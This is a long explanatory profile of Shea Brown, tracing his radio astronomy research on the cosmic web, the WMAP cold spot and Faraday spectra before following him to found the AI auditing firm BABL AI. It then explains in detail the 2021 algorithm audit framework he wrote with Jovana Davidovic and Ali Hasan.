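# Shea Brown: from radio astronomy to founding the AI auditing firm BABL AI

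## What did Shea Brown study as a radio astronomer?

Shea Brown is an astrophysicist and the founder of BABL AI, an Iowa City company that audits artificial intelligence systems. Brown received a doctorate from the University of Minnesota in June 2009, was a Bolton Fellow at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and then taught in the University of Iowa's Department of Physics and Astronomy for about twelve years. Brown founded BABL AI in 2018, while still at Iowa. An undated profile by ForHumanity, a non-profit that drafts audit rules for AI, lists Brown as both the firm's chief executive and a member of the Iowa faculty.

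As a radio astronomer, Brown mostly worked on finding the thin, magnetized gas between galaxies through the radio waves it gives off. This was the aim of Brown's 2009 doctoral thesis, *Probing Large-Scale Structure with Radio Observations*, supervised by the Minnesota radio astronomer Lawrence Rudnick. Brown was still working on the problem in 2017.

### Radio waves from the cosmic web

Galaxies gather in clusters. Filaments of galaxies link the clusters, and large voids lie between them. Astronomers call this network of galaxies, gas and dark matter the cosmic web. Ordinary matter makes up about 5 percent of the mass and energy of the universe, and astronomers have not found roughly half of the ordinary matter that should exist nearby. In simulations, the missing half is gas in the filaments, at 100,000 to 10 million degrees. Gas in the cores of clusters is hot and dense enough to shine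 in X-rays, but the filament gas is practically invisible at most wavelengths.

Radio telescopes offer another way to study filaments. Gas often falls onto filaments and clusters faster than the local speed of sound, which creates shock waves. The shocks accelerate electrons to nearly the speed of light, and in a magnetic field these electrons spiral around the field lines and give off radio waves called synchrotron emission. Detecting this emission in a filament would reveal both the fast electrons and the magnetic field. The field's strength could help settle whether cosmic magnetism came out of galaxies or dates from the early universe.

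Synchrotron waves are also polarized, meaning that they vibrate mostly in one direction, which is set by the direction of the magnetic field. A shock strengthens the polarization by squashing a tangled field into a sheet. In his thesis, Brown borrows the astronomer John Wardle's comparison to a plate of spaghetti, which looks tangled from above, but from the side the strands seem to lie in horizontal stripes. Polarization at the edge of a cluster is therefore a hint of a shock, though large-scale fields can produce it without one.

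On the way to Earth the waves cross more magnetized gas, which turns their direction of polarization. This is Faraday rotation, and in the simplest case it follows

angle = intrinsic angle + RM × wavelength²

The rotation measure (RM), in radians per square metre, grows with the density of electrons and the strength of the magnetic field along the line of sight. An astronomer who knows the RM and the density can work out the strength of the field along that line.

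For 0809+39, a faint, spread-out radio source in the thesis, Brown used an RM of +12. The square of a 21-centimetre wavelength is 0.044 square metres, so the polarization turns by 0.53 radians, or about 30 degrees. At 85 centimetres the square is 0.7225 square metres, and the polarization turns by about 497 degrees. A polarization direction looks the same after half a turn, so 497 degrees is indistinguishable from 137. With only two wavelengths, an observer cannot count the half turns, and many values of RM fit equally well. Astronomers therefore observe at many closely spaced wavelengths and search the whole range of possible RM values. This produces a Faraday spectrum, the kind of data on which Brown later trained a neural network.

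### The cold spot and the void

Brown's most disputed result came before the doctorate, in a paper led by Rudnick. NASA's WMAP satellite had mapped the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, and found a patch in the southern sky, about 10 degrees across, that was colder than expected from the standard theory. Rudnick, Brown and Williams (2007), in *Extragalactic Radio Sources and the WMAP Cold Spot*, examined the same patch in the NVSS, a 21-centimetre survey of the sky by the Very Large Array radio telescope.

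They found a dip of 20 to 45 percent in the brightness and number of radio sources. Within one degree of the centre, the count of sources above 5 millijanskys (a measure of radio brightness) was 45 percent below normal, give or take 8. When they included sources down to the survey's limit of 2.5 millijanskys, the shortfall was 23 percent, give or take 3. They also checked whether the missing sources could have caused an error in subtracting foreground radio emission from the WMAP map, producing a false cold spot. The largest error they could construct was about 3 millionths of a degree, against an observed dip of 73 millionths at the same resolution.

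Rudnick and colleagues proposed that a void caused the spot. Light loses energy as it enters a void, because the matter outside pulls it back, and regains energy as it leaves. Dark energy weakens the void's gravitational effect while the light is crossing, so the light regains less than it lost and comes out slightly colder. Cosmologists call this the integrated Sachs-Wolfe effect. From the spot's size and temperature, they calculated that the void had to be completely empty and about 140 megaparsecs (some 460 million light years) in radius, at a redshift of 1 or less. Redshift measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched light, and so indicates distance. They estimated the probability of a void that large at 5 in 10 billion, but this was a long extrapolation from the statistics of known voids, which stopped at voids of about 30 megaparsecs.

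They also acknowledged that the analysis was after the fact, since they had looked at this patch because it was already famous. Smith and Huterer (2008), in *No evidence for the cold spot in the NVSS radio survey*, based their rebuttal largely on that point. The most striking dip in source counts in the 2007 paper, about 5 standard deviations (sigma) at face value, was in a one-degree circle not centred on the cold spot, and it appeared when only sources above 5 millijanskys were counted. Better estimates of the expected number of sources and its scatter reduced the dip to 3.4 sigma. Allowing for the freedom to choose the circle reduced it to 2.5 sigma, and a different brightness cut produced an excess of sources about as significant as the deficit.

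Smith and Huterer raised a second issue, which is a weaker objection to the 2007 paper. The NVSS is less complete in a broad stripe of the southern sky, and the cold spot lies inside it. Comparing the spot with the whole sky gives a false deficit of 3.1 sigma, which disappears when the spot is compared with regions at the same declination (the celestial equivalent of latitude). But Smith and Huterer conceded that Rudnick's team had compared the spot mainly with nearby sky, where the stripe should have little effect.

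On a CSIRO research page last updated in September 2010, Brown still described the finding as evidence for the largest void in the known universe, but said it had proved "highly controversial". That year, two narrow, deep surveys found no significant void between redshifts 0.5 and 0.9, roughly where the 2007 paper had placed it. In *Detection of a Supervoid Aligned with the Cold Spot* (2014), Szapudi and colleagues reported a different, nearer void in the same direction, at a redshift of about 0.22. Its radius was around 300 megaparsecs, twice that of the void reported in 2007, but it was only about 14 percent emptier than average. They thought it a plausible cause of the spot. Mackenzie and colleagues, in *Evidence against a supervoid causing the CMB Cold Spot* (2017), measured redshifts for about 7,000 galaxies and found three voids too small to explain the spot.

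In *The DES view of the Eridanus supervoid and the CMB Cold Spot*, Kovács, Jeffrey and colleagues (2021) used the Dark Energy Survey to confirm the nearer void, both in galaxy counts and in the way its gravity bends light. In the standard model, such a void should cool the background by about 20 millionths of a degree. The centre of the spot is colder by about 150 millionths, so the void accounts for 10 to 20 percent of the effect.

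*The CMB cold spot under the lens* (Owusu, da Silveira Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a bigger void could lie beyond the reach of the galaxy surveys. It used the background radiation, which a large void at any distance should distort. In one version of the map, temperature data alone had favoured a large void by 56 to 1, but adding the distortion changed the odds to 13 to 1 against. A second version gave 20 to 1 against. This is probably the strongest evidence against the 2007 explanation, because it does not depend on how far the galaxy surveys reach.

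Kovács and colleagues point out that other very large voids seem to cool the background about five times more than the standard model predicts. If that excess is real, the nearer void could explain the whole spot, but nobody has explained the excess. Other researchers have abandoned the void explanation. *The CMB Cold Spot as predicted by foregrounds around nearby galaxies* (2023) attributes the spot to foreground effects near galaxies, and *Evidence for a sign change of the ISW effect* (2025) reports that in the very nearby universe the sky looks cold around galaxies and warm in voids, the opposite of what Rudnick's team needed.

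### Shocks in and around clusters

Brown's work on galaxy clusters has been less disputed. Many clusters contain a halo, a diffuse patch of synchrotron emission around the centre, and some have a relic, a patch near the edge that astronomers generally attribute to a shock. The electrons that produce this emission lose their energy within about 100 million years, before they can travel far, so something must have energized them close to where they are now.

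All the relics known at the time belonged to rich clusters bright in X-rays. Brown argued in the thesis that 0809+39 was "likely" the first exception, because it had no X-ray cluster to match its radio output and its southern part lay along a filament of galaxies. A second project, led by Rudnick, reprocessed the NVSS polarization data to show features far larger than the survey could normally detect. It found hundreds of diffuse sources and a new loop of emission in our galaxy.

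The most detailed study was of the Coma cluster, a nearby cluster that is still growing. In *Diffuse Radio Emission in/around the Coma Cluster*, Brown and Rudnick (2010) observed it with the Green Bank telescope in West Virginia and the Westerbork array in the Netherlands, and reported two structures.

One was an extension of Coma's relic, which doubled its length to about 2 megaparsecs. Next to the relic's inner edge they found a "wall" of galaxies of similar width, falling into the cluster. This persuaded them that the relic marked a shock from infalling material, whereas other relics seemed to come from shocks travelling outwards after a collision. They were right to call the extension tentative, because a bright background source, Coma A, overlaps that part of the relic and they had to subtract it by hand. The polarization also appears in two older data sets, which supports the detection.

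The second structure was a sharp western edge to the halo. Along the southern half of this edge, the X-ray brightness also drops and the gas temperature doubles towards the cluster, as expected at a shock. Along the northern half, the temperature falls towards the cluster. Brown and Rudnick suggested that unrelated gas along the line of sight might be affecting the measurements, or that the edge was not a single shock. Brown wrote on the CSIRO page in 2010 that others had since identified one of the two structures in X-rays.

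They also compared the halo's radio and X-ray brightness point by point, and found that the radio brightness rose as the X-ray brightness to the power 0.62. Simple models in which shocks accelerate the electrons directly predict a power of about 1, and models in which collisions between protons produce the electrons predict 1.3 to 1.7. Neither fits, but a third idea, in which turbulence re-energizes old electrons, could allow the observed value. Later, *The Coma cluster at LOFAR frequencies II* (2022) described a new faint arc to the north-east that may be another relic of infalling matter, though more data are needed.

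### Looking below the noise

The synchrotron emission expected from the filaments of the cosmic web is far weaker than that from its clusters, and the Milky Way's own synchrotron emission outshines it. Brown, Farnsworth and Rudnick (2009) tried to get around this statistically in *Cross-Correlation of Diffuse Synchrotron and Large-Scale Structures*, published in a journal in 2010. They compared a radio map with a map of galaxy numbers for the same piece of sky to see whether radio brightness and galaxy numbers rise and fall together.

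At each point, the calculation multiplies the radio map's departure from its average by the galaxy map's, then adds up the products and scales the total. Milky Way emission and receiver noise are unrelated to the positions of distant galaxies, so their contributions tend to cancel. Filament emission should follow the galaxies, so its contributions add up. In the ideal case, the signal-to-noise ratio grows as the square root of the number of independent patches, so a signal one tenth as strong as the noise in each patch would reach 3 sigma after 900 patches.

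The test found no correlation between galaxies in two distance ranges and the radio emission in a field 34 degrees on a side, taken from a 1.4 GHz survey by a German 25-metre telescope. To find out how faint a signal the method could detect, the three added artificial filaments to the radio map and brightened them until the correlation reached 3 sigma. For the nearer galaxies, filaments of 1 millikelvin were enough, well below the survey's ordinary detection limit of 50 millikelvin. This required first removing the broad glow of the Milky Way, because without that step the threshold was 100 millikelvin.

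If the electrons and the field hold equal energy, 1 millikelvin corresponds to a field of about 0.2 microgauss, near some theoretical predictions. The thesis presents this as an upper limit, which is a little too strong because the simulated signal included dense clumps of galaxies. With filaments alone, the threshold rose to 11 millikelvins. The simulation also assumed that radio emission follows galaxies exactly, which Brown, Farnsworth and Rudnick called an oversimplification. According to the review *Cosmic Magnetism in Centimeter and Meter Wavelength Radio Astronomy* (2017), the emission should follow shocks, which may not be where the galaxies are.

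Two papers in 2017 went further. For one of them, *Low Frequency Radio Constraints on the Synchrotron Cosmic Web*, Vernstrom, Brown and other co-authors used the Murchison Widefield Array in Australia at 180 MHz. They found correlations, but these included contributions from ordinary radio sources and the Milky Way, so the study again produced only limits. The limits on the magnetic field ranged from 0.03 to 1.98 microgauss, depending heavily on how the emission changes with frequency.

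Brown, Vernstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Limiting Magnetic Fields in the Cosmic Web with Diffuse Radio Emission*, replaced the galaxy map with a simulation of the local universe that predicts where the radio emission should be. They compared it with a 2.3 GHz survey by the Parkes telescope in Australia, using the 26 percent of the sky that was clean enough. Again there was no detection. They had to make the simulated emission about 800 times brighter before the method picked it up, which gave these 3 sigma limits:

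| Quantity | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Average radio brightness of filaments at 2.3 GHz | 0.16 millijansky per square arcminute |
| Magnetic field in filaments, simple average | 0.03 microgauss |
| Magnetic field in filaments, weighted by density | 0.13 microgauss |
| Primordial magnetic field | 1.0 nanogauss |

The last figure is tighter than the 4.4 nanogauss that the Planck satellite team had obtained from the microwave background, but it depends on Brown and colleagues' assumption that fast protons carry 1 percent as much energy as the hot gas. Evidence from Coma allows a share as low as 0.1 percent. By their formula, that would raise the field limits about threefold, to roughly 0.4 microgauss in filaments (weighted by density) and 3 nanogauss for the primordial field.

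In 2023 Vernstrom led another team, without Brown, that reported a polarized radio signal from the cosmic web. They averaged radio maps around many pairs of neighbouring clusters so that faint emission common to the pairs would build up. Polarization is expected if shocks produce the emission. Averaging can't show which filaments emit radio waves, and identifying individual ones will require deeper maps.

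## How did Brown come to found BABL AI, and with whom?

By the time Brown founded BABL AI, he had used machine learning in his astronomy research and was working with two philosophers at the University of Iowa, Jovana Davidovic and Ali Hasan, on how to audit an algorithm.

### A neural network for Faraday spectra

In *Classifying Complex Faraday Spectra with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017; published in a journal in 2019), Brown, Bergerud and colleagues trained a neural network to detect a particular error in measurements of Faraday rotation. The usual calculation assumes one radio source behind one cloud of magnetized gas, but sometimes two sources lie in the same direction, each with its own rotation measure (RM), and their waves mix. Farnsworth, Rudnick and Brown showed in 2011 that such a pair can look like a single source whose RM is neither that of either source nor their average.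 The error can be larger than the uncertainty the astronomer would calculate, so the astronomer has no sign that the measurement is wrong.

This mattered for POSSUM, a planned survey of more than a million polarized sources with the ASKAP telescope in Australia. The first POSSUM catalogue was to include only "simple" sources, with one RM each, so the survey needed an automatic way to exclude "complex" ones. One existing approach, which Brown had tried in an internal POSSUM report in 2011, was to calculate how spread out a spectrum is and pick a threshold. Another was to fit several models to each spectrum and compare them, but this takes a long search for each one. A convolutional neural network (CNN), which learns filters for recognizing patterns in data, needs a long search only once, during training.

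The team trained the network on simulated spectra, for which they knew the right answers. For a pair of sources, the polarized signal at wavelength λ is

P(λ²) = P₁e^(2i(χ₁ + φ₁λ²)) + P₂e^(2i(χ₂ + φ₂λ²))

Here P₁ and P₂ are the strengths of the two sources, χ₁ and χ₂ are their intrinsic polarization angles, and φ₁ and φ₂ are their RMs. A simple source has P₂ = 0. The team fixed P₁ at 1 and drew the rest at random, with P₂ between 0 and 1, the RMs between −50 and +50 radians per square metre, and the noise in each channel between 0 and a third of the first source's strength. They calculated the signal in 900 channels between 700 and 1,800 MHz and converted each signal into a Faraday spectrum.

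The training set contained 100,000 spectra, about half of them complex. The team used a separate validation set of 30,000 to check during training whether the network was still improving. They ran 100 passes through the training set, saw no improvement after the 55th, and kept the version from that pass. They tested it on 100,000 new spectra. For each spectrum, the network produced a number between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that the source was complex, and the team counted anything above 0.5 as complex.

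The network took 3,618 of the 50,201 complex sources for simple ones, an error rate of 7.2 percent. It took 1,481 of the 49,799 simple sources for complex ones, or 3.0 percent. In most of the missed pairs the second source was faint or the two RMs were close together. The team therefore looked for limits within which the network would find at least 99 percent of the complex sources, and settled on three:

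- The main source is at least 5 times as strong as the noise.
- The second source is more than a tenth as strong as the main one.
- The two RMs differ by more than 2.3 radians per square metre.

| | All test sources | Within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Complex sources | 50,201 | 25,584 |
| Complex sources taken for simple | 3,618 (7.2%) | 247 (0.97%) |
| Simple sources | 49,799 | 29,350 |
| Simple sources taken for complex | 1,481 (3.0%) | 69 (0.24%) |

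The limits improve the error rates, but they remove 45 percent of the test sources, including about half of the complex ones, and 3,371 of the 3,618 misses are among the sources removed. The brightness limit is also stricter than it sounds. It removed about 41 percent of the simple sources, which makes sense only if the team compared the source with the noise in a single channel. Combining 900 channels reduces the noise by a factor of 30, so a source right at the limit would be about 150 times as strong as the noise in the finished spectrum.

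The other two limits can be applied only in a simulation, because an astronomer with a real spectrum can measure the source's brightness but does not know whether there is a second source, let alone its strength or RM. So a source that the network classifies as simple could still have a faint or close companion, as Brown and colleagues acknowledged. They were less worried about close pairs, because these can still be used to study the gas in front of them. Such pairs are also very hard to separate. If the RMs of two sources differ by 2.3 radians per square metre, the difference between their polarization angles changes by only about 20 degrees across the whole frequency range.

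The paper also gives a 99 percent chance, within the limits, that a source the network classifies as simple is simple. That figure depends on how common complex sources are, and about half the test sources were complex. If nine in ten real sources were complex, about 8 percent of those classified as simple would be complex, at the same error rates. The simulation also left out groups of three sources and sources in which the gas that emits the waves is mixed with the gas that rotates them. Brown and colleagues listed both as future work.

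### The first audit

Brown's accounts of the move into auditing are short. Introducing an undated interview in *Algorithmic Auditing... it's Not Rocket Science, it's Astrophysics*, the podcaster Krystyn Gutu says Brown founded BABL AI after realizing that there were "countless examples of bias in AI". The interview also covered Brown's use of AI in astrophysics, where there is a great deal of data to process.

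In *Algorithm Auditing Framework*, a post on the firm's website, Brown (2021) wrote that he, Davidovic and Hasan had faced the prospect of auditing an algorithm three years earlier. They found plenty of principles and proposals, but no framework they could put into practice without improvising. So they devised one, and had been "quietly stress-testing" it since. They published it in 2021 in the journal *Big Data & Society*.

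The post leaves out most of what a reader would need to check the story. Brown does not name the organisation that wanted the audit, identify the algorithm, or say whether the audit went ahead. It is also unclear whether the firm already existed or grew out of the request. The three years of testing are just as hard to assess because Brown describes no cases.

BABL AI has directly linked Brown's auditing work to his astronomy. *BABL AI CEO Shea Brown Featured on “The Road to Accountable AI”* (Werner, 2024) says that a background in astrophysics and machine learning "led him to the challenges of AI auditing". Jeremy Werner, who manages the firm's communications, was summarizing a podcast interview, not quoting Brown. A similar notice, *BABL AI Founder Dr. Shea Brown Discusses AI Safety, Ethics, and Auditing* (Werner, 2025), starts the story earlier, with a job as a lumberjack in Maine. The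 neural network paper makes a link between the two fields plausible, since Brown had trained a classifier and studied where it failed. However, that paper is entirely about astronomy, and the 2021 post doesn't mention his work in the field.

BABL AI says it has audited AI systems since 2018, but ForHumanity and the Peace Research Institute Oslo both describe it as a "research consultancy". That description probably fits the early years better, since Brown, Davidovic and Hasan began without a method.

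### Leaving the university

Brown ran BABL AI alongside the teaching job for about six years. Sources give different titles for that job. The Gazette, a newspaper in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, called Brown an associate professor, and Brown has used "professor of astrophysics". Gutu gives the title as Associate Professor of Instruction, which is probably exact. The University of Iowa physics department uses it as a separate title for some staff, and American universities generally give it to teachers outside the tenure track.

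Brown's own words fit this. In an episode of the podcast *Irresponsible AI*, Upol Ehsan, a researcher at Georgia Tech, discussed the decision to leave with Brown and asked whether Brown had tenure. Brown answered only that it was "a permanent job". The episode is undated, but they discuss a US government settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, announced in December 2023, as recent news, so they probably recorded it in early 2024.

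Brown had given notice two weeks before, after almost twelve years at Iowa, and planned to work full-time on auditing from June. He told Ehsan that BABL AI had started as a "side hustle" but took up more and more time and now had a fairly big team, so he could no longer do both jobs. The company had just joined a consortium, run by the US standards agency NIST, to work out how to test large AI models. Brown was also leaving because he thought there was a chance to influence how society deals with the risks of AI, and he expected to regret it later "if I don't go all in now".

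On 18 April 2024, between the notice and the planned departure, BABL AI won first place and $25,000 in the Innovation Challenge run by the university's John Pappajohn Entrepreneurial Center (Iowa JPEC). It competed in the division for faculty, staff, graduate students and startups in the university's incubator, where six winners shared $60,000. Across all three divisions, 29 startups shared $135,000. The Gazette's *AI audit idea wins top prize at UI innovation challenge* (2024) confirms the amounts, though much of its wording matches the centre's announcement. The prize was for a promising business, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the firm's audits.

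Brown seems to have left as planned. The University of Iowa physics directory did not list Shea Brown in May 2026, so ForHumanity's undated profile, which still places Brown on the faculty, is out of date.

### Davidovic and Hasan

Davidovic is an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Iowa and BABL AI's chief ethics officer. She received a doctorate from the University of Minnesota in 2011, and most of her research is on the ethics of war. Her faculty page lists papers on proportionate killing, refugees, human rights and international criminal courts. Many concern harm to people who are not the intended target. A 2018 paper, for example, treats civilian displacement as a significant collateral harm of war.

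The earliest AI publication on that page is her 2021 audit paper with Brown and Hasan. In 2018 she therefore probably brought the firm long practice in working out whom a decision harms and when the harm is justified, more than knowledge of AI. She has also worked extensively as an ethics consultant, according to Radio Stockdale, a podcast on ethics.

Her research has since moved towards AI in war. She was a resident fellow at the United States Naval Academy in 2021–22 and is a senior researcher at PRIO. In February 2025, the University of Iowa reported that Davidovic had won a grant of 11.5 million Norwegian kroner (about $1 million) from the Research Council of Norway (Zaluska, 2025). The grant is for a three-year project to give militaries and weapons makers practical ways to reduce the risk that AI-enabled weapons will harm civilians. Her team planned to interview developers about how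 they make decisions at each stage, from design and testing to procurement and use. The partners include two Norwegian ministries and the Norwegian Red Cross.

That October, in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Davidovic (2025) addressed the common demand that humans keep "meaningful" control of such weapons. She argued that humans can exert control in several ways, and that policymakers need to distinguish them before they can write rules that reduce risk. The weapons project is based at PRIO, so it is separate from her work at BABL AI. At BABL AI, she leads the ethics and risk practice for clients in defence, government, finance, insurance and healthcare, according to Werner (2026), in *BABL AI Ethics Chief Featured in Iowa Magazine for Global Work*.

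Hasan, also a philosopher at Iowa, is a senior advisor to the firm. The University of Iowa's *Ali Hasan* lists his main field as epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. He has a doctorate from the University of Washington and also works on ethics, the philosophy of mind and the philosophy of religion. More recently, he has worked on ethical and epistemological questions about AI. In August 2024 he wrote a post for the American Philosophical Association's blog on the tendency to treat AI systems as if they were human. Werner (2024) announced the post on the firm's site.

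His contribution is harder to identify than Davidovic's because Brown, in his 2021 post, credits the framework to all three without saying who did what. As an epistemologist, he was well placed to help decide how much evidence an auditor needs to support a conclusion.

### The company in 2026

As of August 2026, BABL AI's *About Us* page lists Brown as founder and chief executive, and Davidovic, Jeffery Recker (chief operating officer) and Khoa Lam (chief product officer) as co-founders. *The BABL Way*, a company document from December 2023, lists Brown as "CEO & Founder" but gives the other three only their officer titles.

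Davidovic was working with Brown by about 2018, if the 2021 post is right. The evidence for Recker and Lam starts much later. Recker (2023) posted at least three episodes of the firm's podcast, *Lunchtime BABLing*, on 3 February 2023. The series was meant to be weekly, so the episodes were probably made before that date, and Recker may already have been working there. The evidence for Lam starts in May 2023, when Recker introduced an interview with "BABL AI auditor and technical expert, Khoa Lam". Lam was chief product officer by the end of that year.

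Both had joined by these dates, but either may have been there earlier. The 2023 document does not settle the question, because it does not call Davidovic a co-founder either. Still, the firm may have given Recker and Lam the title "co-founder" for building the company up rather than for starting it. Hasan, who was there for the first audit request, does not have that title.

Benjamin Lange was a senior advisor by December 2023 and still was in 2026. The firm has at least one other philosopher, senior consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin, who has a doctorate from Columbia University. He has also worked on standards for finding and disclosing harmful flaws in AI systems, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Borhane Blili-Hamelin*.

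The August 2026 team page lists 23 people. Four have the title of AI auditor and ten are advisors or consultants, so the firm probably has well under 23 full-time staff.

BABL AI sells audits, consulting and training. In September 2026 the audits on its website, where Werner (2026) posts the company news, included:

- an audit based on NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk
- an audit for the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms
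- a bias audit named after the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US law on discrimination at work
- a more general audit of legal compliance

The training includes a certificate for AI auditors and another on the EU's AI Act. Students on the auditor course finish with a project, which can involve a large language model. Mert Çuhadaroğlu, who manages the programme from Istanbul, reviews their work. In February 2026, in *Lunchtime BABLing with Dr. Shea Brown*, Recker and Brown (2026) announced a more technical course on testing AI systems and on red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The course runs for five weeks, with about 30 places in the first group, and teaches students to write a test plan, carry it out and draw conclusions they can defend. The firm plans to turn it into another certificate.

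## How does the 2021 audit framework by Brown, Davidovic and Hasan work?

Brown, Davidovic and Hasan published their audit method in January 2021 in *The algorithm audit*, an eight-page commentary in the journal *Big Data & Society*. Under this method, an auditor works out whose interests an algorithm could harm, tests the algorithm, and matches the results to the possible harms.

Brown, Davidovic and Hasan criticized high-level principles as too general to put into practice. They also criticized narrower proposals for testing technical notions of fairness or transparency while ignoring the social setting. In *The Algorithm Audit*, a post on the journal's blog, Brown (2021) added that auditors who make up a method as they go may miss some harms. The criticism about generality was harsh on at least one work the paper cited, Raji and colleagues' 2020 framework for internal audits. Brackmann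 writes in *Keeping AI in Check* that this framework specifies phases of development and the documents that go with them.

Brown, Davidovic and Hasan defined an ethical algorithm audit as an assessment of an algorithm's negative impact on stakeholders' rights and interests, which also identifies the features or situations that cause it. A stakeholder is anyone the algorithm's use could affect. The definition leaves out benefits because regulators mainly want to find and limit harm.

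*Ethics-based AI auditing* (Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki, 2024), a review of 93 studies, contrasts the 2021 definition with a rival one, in which the auditor checks an organisation's behaviour against principles or norms. That auditor starts with a fixed standard, whereas an auditor using the 2021 definition has to find out what could go wrong. Under the 2021 definition, a system could follow all of its maker's principles and still do badly.

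### Purpose, context and stakeholders

The auditor first establishes the audit's purpose. A regulator may want to know whether an algorithm meets legal standards, while a vendor or buyer may want to find and reduce risks. Others, such as voters or investors, may want a general ethical assessment before deciding whether to deal with a company.

Next, the auditor describes the context, including the algorithm's stated purpose, who uses it, what they do with its output and whether a person can intervene. The auditor also asks how well the training data represent the people being assessed, and what harms human decision-makers already cause in the same field.

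The same code can pass an audit in one context and fail in another. Brown and colleagues use "algorithm" to mean the whole system around the code, including how data come in and how people act on the results. In their example of a tool that rates loan applicants, the harm may depend less on statistical bias than on how the loan officer uses the rating. In another example, a landlord automatically rejects every tenant who scores below a cutoff. The auditor should find out how the landlord chose the cutoff and test how small changes to it would affect different social groups. If a second landlord used the same scores only to decide which applications to read first, a low score would do less damage. A good audit result therefore applies to one use of the software, and a vendor can't assume it holds for a new customer.

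The auditor then lists every stakeholder interest that the algorithm could plausibly affect. For software that grades essays, the stakeholders include students, parents, teachers, the school, the vendor, education regulators and society. The auditor also has to separate groups within a category, because an algorithm may treat students of colour differently from other students, or cause particular trouble for digital passport users who wear a hijab.

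### Scoring the algorithm

With the interests listed, the auditor turns to the algorithm and scores it on a set of metrics, which are features that matter ethically in that context. The paper has 13, in five groups:

| Group | Metrics | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Societal bias; statistical bias | Does one racial group get systematically lower scores? |
| Effectiveness | Accuracy; stability and repeatability; efficiency of data use | Does the same input give the same output on two different days? |
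| Transparency | Transparency of architecture; explainability; transparency of use; transparency of data use and collection | Do people know that an algorithm is assessing them? |
| Direct impacts | Potential for misuse and abuse; infringement of legal rights | Could someone use the algorithm for a destructive purpose? |
| Security and access | Security and access in use; data security and access | Who can see the data, including anything the algorithm infers? |

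The score can be a number from 1 to 5, a category such as "good" or "bad", or a written assessment. Brown and colleagues consider a written assessment the most informative, with test results to support it.

The relevancy matrix is a table that connects the scores to the interests, with interests along one side and metrics along the other. In each cell, the auditor rates how much poor performance on that metric would threaten that interest and, in a detailed audit, gives a written reason for the rating. Each cell's final result is the metric score followed by the relevancy score. A low metric score paired with high relevance indicates a likely harm.

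If each of the seven stakeholders in the essay-grading case had four interests, a full matrix would compare 28 interests with 13 metrics, and the auditor would have to fill in and justify 364 cells. Splitting students into groups would add more cells.

### The essay-grading example

Brown and colleagues illustrate the matrix with a fictitious essay grader, two student interests (privacy and non-discrimination) and two metrics (societal bias and transparency of data use and collection). They rate the four cells as follows:

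- Societal bias has **low** relevance to privacy, because a grader that favours richer students does not thereby expose anyone's data.
- Transparency of data use has **high** relevance to privacy, because privacy depends heavily on what students know about and consent to.
- Societal bias has **high** relevance to non-discrimination.
- Transparency of data use has **medium** relevance to non-discrimination, because the vendor might use students' essays to update the algorithm, which could compound an existing bias.

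They stop at the relevancy ratings and give no metric scores. Suppose, as an invented case, that the grader scores high on societal bias, meaning that it performs well and shows little bias, but low on transparency of data use. The pairs would then be:

| Student interest | Societal bias (invented score: high) | Transparency of data use (invented score: low) |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | high, low | **low, high** |
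| Non-discrimination | high, high | low, medium |

The auditor would flag only the cell in bold. A regulator looks first at the interests it has authority over, so a privacy regulator would find a problem, but an agency that enforces only discrimination law would find nothing to act on. The vendor has to explain a low-high pair for any interest, because the problem could damage its reputation or finances as well as harm the students. Here, the vendor might respond by telling students how long it keeps their essays and whether it trains on them. If the two invented scores were swapped, the privacy problem would disappear and the discrimination agency would have a case.

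The example also shows two weaknesses. There is no clear rule for a low-medium pair, so one auditor might report it and another might not. Transparency is also an imperfect stand-in for privacy, because a vendor that openly sold students' essays could score high on transparency. In a full audit, the auditor would have to catch that problem with the metrics for data security or direct impacts.

### What the authors left open

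Brown and colleagues called the framework a sketch that was not yet ready to implement, and Brown described it on the firm's website as "initial (and very incomplete) thoughts". They conceded that they had not written the standard rubric that every form of scoring needs. This is probably the most serious omission, because a vendor could choose a lenient scale without one. They also set aside the questions of who should perform audits, how regulators should organize them and who holds power over whom, saying that the method was not only for state regulation.

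They also admitted that direct impacts do not fit the framework neatly. An auditor cannot decide whether an autonomous weapon violates someone's rights without considering that person's interests, but metric scores in the framework are supposed to be independent of interests. They kept the category because it covers some of the most blatant abuses.

Separating metrics from interests is central to the design. To score societal bias, the auditor checks whether some group gets systematically higher or lower scores, and considers harm only in the matrix. Brown and colleagues argued that this lets separate teams work independently, reuse each other's analysis, compare algorithms and avoid counting the same problem twice. Brown added in the blog post that the separation forces the auditor to think about each stakeholder explicitly.

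This works better for measuring things than for deciding what to measure. An auditor has to choose which groups to compare and, when measuring accuracy, which errors matter more. A hiring algorithm can reject good candidates or recommend bad ones, and recommending bad ones matters more when the job is in medicine. The hiring example comes from *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, a 2022 paper by Hasan, Brown, Davidovic and two others. They concluded from their own practice that an initial assessment of ethical risk must guide the choice of tests.

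This qualifies the 2021 paper's position, although in that paper context already guided the choice of metrics. To keep some independence, the auditors agree on the scope with the client after the risk assessment and don't change it afterwards. They also finalize the test data before testing starts. They say that ideally the people who select the data would not also run the tests, but their team was too small for that.

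The 2022 paper fills two other gaps. The 2021 matrix records how badly a flaw could threaten an interest, but not how likely the harm is or whether people would do better without the algorithm. An auditor using it would flag a biased essay grader even if the teachers it replaced were more biased. Hasan and colleagues multiply the size of each harm by its likelihood, and do the same for the closest non-AI alternative.

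### Would two auditors agree?

Brown and colleagues said a genuine audit should be consistent and repeatable, but they reported no test of whether two auditors would produce the same scores. In a similar task, described in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the likelihood and severity of harm from mental health AI. Their agreement was 0.16 on likelihood and 0.19 on severity, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and anything below 0.40 is poor. Much of the disagreement came from different clinical approaches, so asking the experts to be more careful would probably not have removed it.

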